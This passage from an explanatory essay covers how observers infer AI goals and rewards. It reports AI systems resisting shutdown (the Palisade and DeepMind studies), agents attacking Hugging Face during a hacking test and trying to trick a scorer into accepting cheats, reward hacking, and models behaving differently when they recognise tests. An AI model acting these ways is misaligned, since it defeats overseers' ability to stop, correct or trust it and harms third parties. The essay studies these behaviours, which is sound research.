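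P(a | β) is the probability that the Boltzmann rule gives to the observed action *a* for the given goal. The second term is the score for a blind guess. Suppose a mouse can turn left or right and goes towards some cheese 80 per cent of the time. With the best β, the average log-probability of its choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a guess, so MEG is 0.19. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, MEG is 0.69, the maximum.

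A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MEG therefore measures how much the cheese matters to the mouse's movements, but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it. The score also depends on how easy the goal is to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the score for an optimal policy fell, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying.

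MEG is hard to apply to a language model's text. If the goal can be "produce exactly this output", any system that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score. Armstrong and Mindermann used that goal as the made-up reward function in their argument. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the observer has to choose some other outcome the system might be trying to affect, and that a poor choice can make the score misleadingly low. The observer must also be able to try different policies in the system's environment.

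Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that even the mouse's goal is unclear. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and all three goals explain the same run. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because each shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That is true, but every posterior in plan recognition likewise depends on a list of hypotheses, and Orseau and colleagues themselves call their probability subjective. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state the goal and the alternatives they compared it with. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats defining "goal" precisely enough to measure it as an open problem for mathematicians.

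A low score may also mean that a system tried and failed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's result with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, which it can measure as often as it likes with an inaccurate ruler. The researchers first test how well it measures a block when that is its only task. Suppose two random blocks would make a 15 cm tower, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and it builds one of 16 cm. It has made half the gain its skill allows, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements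 when measuring was part of a larger task. Those models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, as it moves through grids to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference to the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than the layout. It also fetched a key when a locked door blocked the way. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress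 in games.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network, called a probe, to decode from the model's internal activity what the model represented in each square of the grid. An observer can use the probe to look for false beliefs. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. A false belief about the grid would explain those moves without making the model any less goal-directed. However, some of these matches are probably luck, since a bad move on one grid is often a good move on a slightly different one. Across all moves, the model's choices fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, at 87 per cent against 83. Changing the internal activity in one layer also didn't change what the model did, so they haven't shown that the model acts on the decoded grid.

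*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of beliefs that needs only the model's answers. The observer asks about the same case in many different ways, then checks whether a single number, the strength of the supposed belief, can reconstruct all the answers. If different wordings produce conflicting answers, no single number can reconstruct them, and attributing a belief to the model won't help to predict it.

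### Recovering the reward used in training

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the language model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An observer who applies IRL to such a model can compare the inferred reward with the one used in training, a comparison that is impossible with people.

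Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with two small language models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first used a known reward model to train both to avoid toxic language. They then looked for a reward that scored non-toxic text above toxic text by a clear margin, doubling the penalty whenever the toxic text scored higher. The inferred reward was a weighted sum of the numbers the language model uses to represent a text. The table shows how well it sorted 500 new sentences and how often language models trained with each reward produced toxic text.

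| Language model | Sentences sorted correctly | Toxic output before RLHF | After RLHF with the original reward | After RLHF with the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 84% | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 89% | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The inferred rewards worked about as well as the original, but the test was easy because the algorithm learned from sentences already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, which revealed in advance what the reward was about. The larger model's results also make it doubtful that the accuracy came from observing behaviour. RLHF had barely changed how often that model produced toxic text, yet its inferred reward was more accurate than the smaller model's. The procedure may largely have trained a classifier to recognise toxicity.

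The ambiguity of rewards appeared here too. The algorithm produced 60 versions of the smaller model's reward, one after each round of training. Eight of them sorted sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength, because a developer can pick the version that suits the task. But it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know what a model's training rewarded.

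*IR³* (2026) needs no labels for good and bad text. It compares a language model after RLHF with the same model before it, and assumes that training has changed the probability of each response *y* to a prompt *x* as follows:

P(y | x, after) = P(y | x, before) × exp(R(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If training raises the probability of a polite answer from 10 to 40 per cent and lowers that of a rude one from 20 to 5, the polite answer's reward is higher than the rude one's by log 4 + log 4, or about 2.8. Nobody can list every possible response to calculate Z(x), so the method trains a reward network to pick out the trained model's one response from several by the earlier version, and Z(x) cancels out. The method is meant to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what its developers wanted.

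*IR³* acknowledges that the ambiguity of rewards remains. The formula also implies that only changes in behaviour affect R, so R would not reveal an aim that the model already had and RLHF left unchanged. As a separate check, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests comparing learned rewards with models of how people infer each other's goals, such as Jara-Ettinger's.

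### Why some models interfered with a shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research gave language models a series of simple problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on. Palisade's full account, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among those that sometimes interfered.

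There are at least three explanations. The models may have a general drive to continue operating. They may be trying to follow instructions but find it unclear whether the task or the shutdown comes first. Or training may have given them a habit of finishing tasks that is strong enough to override some instructions. All three predict interference when the instructions are vague, so the original observation hardly distinguishes them. Their predictions differ when someone states clearly that the shutdown has priority. The table gives the three explanations equal starting probabilities, and the chances in its second column are invented.

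| Explanation | Chance that interference stays common under clear wording | Posterior if it stays common | Posterior if it stops | Prediction with no task left to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to continue | 80% | 59% | 12% | Interference continues |
| Ambiguous instructions | 5% | 4% | 58% | Interference stops |
| Habit of finishing tasks | 50% | 37% | 30% | Interference stops |

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade tested increasingly firm instructions. One asked the model to "please allow yourself to be shut down", the next changed this to "YOU MUST", and the last added that this took priority over any other instruction. Firmer wording made interference with shutdown less common, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often interfered under the last wording. This is strong evidence that ambiguous instructions don't fully explain those models' behaviour.

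In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda got a different result with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The model stopped interfering with the shutdown when they stated in the prompt that complying with it came first. Given this result, ambiguity is the most probable explanation for Gemini's behaviour, based on the figures in the table.

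Still, a weak drive to continue would also give way to a clear instruction, as a comment on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* points out. On this reading, the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help with many goals but doesn't consider this a good enough reason to disobey an explicit order. Testing firmer wording can't distinguish this explanation from ambiguity, because both predict that the interference will stop. A better test would keep the vague wording and remove the unfinished task, as in the last column of the table.

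Another of Palisade's findings fits poorly with the ambiguity explanation. The models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which contains an operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. If the models disobeyed only because it was unclear which instruction had priority, putting the shutdown instruction in the more authoritative place should have made them obey it more often. A habit of finishing tasks fits the finding better, since the user's message may have more influence on what a model does next.

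The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Palisade's title attributes the behaviour to incomplete tasks, not a wish to survive, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda also describe a model that is trying to complete something. A habit of finishing tasks can account for both sets of results if its strength varies between models. But an explanation with an adjustable strength can fit almost any result, so these results support it less than they would support an explanation that had predicted them exactly. It is also unclear how widespread the behaviour is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that, for twelve of the thirteen models, most of Palisade's results could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

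In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the evaluation organisation METR judged that the agents wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and drew on the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning, although 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

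### Repeated runs, stated reasons and recognised tests

An observer can put a language model in the same situation many times, with no memory of earlier runs, and change one thing at a time, which is impossible with a person. Everitt and colleagues compared how carefully the same model measured a block when that was its only task and when it was part of a larger one. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key on one of two equally short paths through a grid and also ran the grid without the key. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, and comparing the two grids showed that the key had changed its route.

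*RevengeBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems can do this kind of investigation themselves. Twelve language models observe a hidden program's behaviour, design experiments and try to reconstruct the program, with varying success. The introduction notes that well-chosen interventions help distinguish mechanisms that fit the same observations. It also criticises plan recognition and IRL for assuming in advance that a goal or reward function explains the behaviour, which may instead come from routines or exceptions. In the shutdown dispute, for example, the behaviour may come from a habit of finishing tasks, which is a routine. Changing only one factor is hard, though, because capital letters that make an instruction clearer may also make the situation look more like a test.

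Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives observers another source of evidence. This reasoning may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what produced the action. In the study by Gusmão and colleagues (2026), GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted the scores it gave to goals. In Arghal and colleagues' study, however, the reasoning seemed to matter. A probe of the model's internal activity predicted its next move correctly 42 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Either the reasoning helped to determine the move or it stated a choice that the probe could not read earlier.

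An observer can treat stated reasoning like any other behaviour and ask how probable it is under each explanation. Suppose a model writes that it only wants to finish its task. If a model with that motive would write this 90 per cent of the time, and one that wants to avoid shutdown would write it 60 per cent of the time, the statement favours the first motive by only 1.5 to 1. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had stronger evidence than stated reasoning alone, because they took an explanation from Gemini's reasoning and then tested it by changing the prompt.

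A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse that moves away from the cheese while a rival is watching. The mouse may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the observer can't tell which without knowing what the mouse believes about its audience. AI agents can take a test's scoring into account. Greenblatt (2026), who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, reports that the agents spent several days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats.

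*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that proofs about what IRL can identify usually assume that the agent's policy doesn't depend on how the observer collects the data. If a model can behave differently during evaluation, that behaviour may not be enough to determine its objective.

Test recognition can have a large effect on the posterior. Suppose an observer assigns a prior probability of 10 per cent to the explanation that a model has a harmful aim, which would lead it to misbehave in one out of five situations it takes to be real. If the model never recognises a test, passing 20 tests lowers that probability to 0.1 per cent. If it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, the same 20 passes lower it only to 7 per cent. If it recognises every test, the probability stays at 10 per cent however many it passes.
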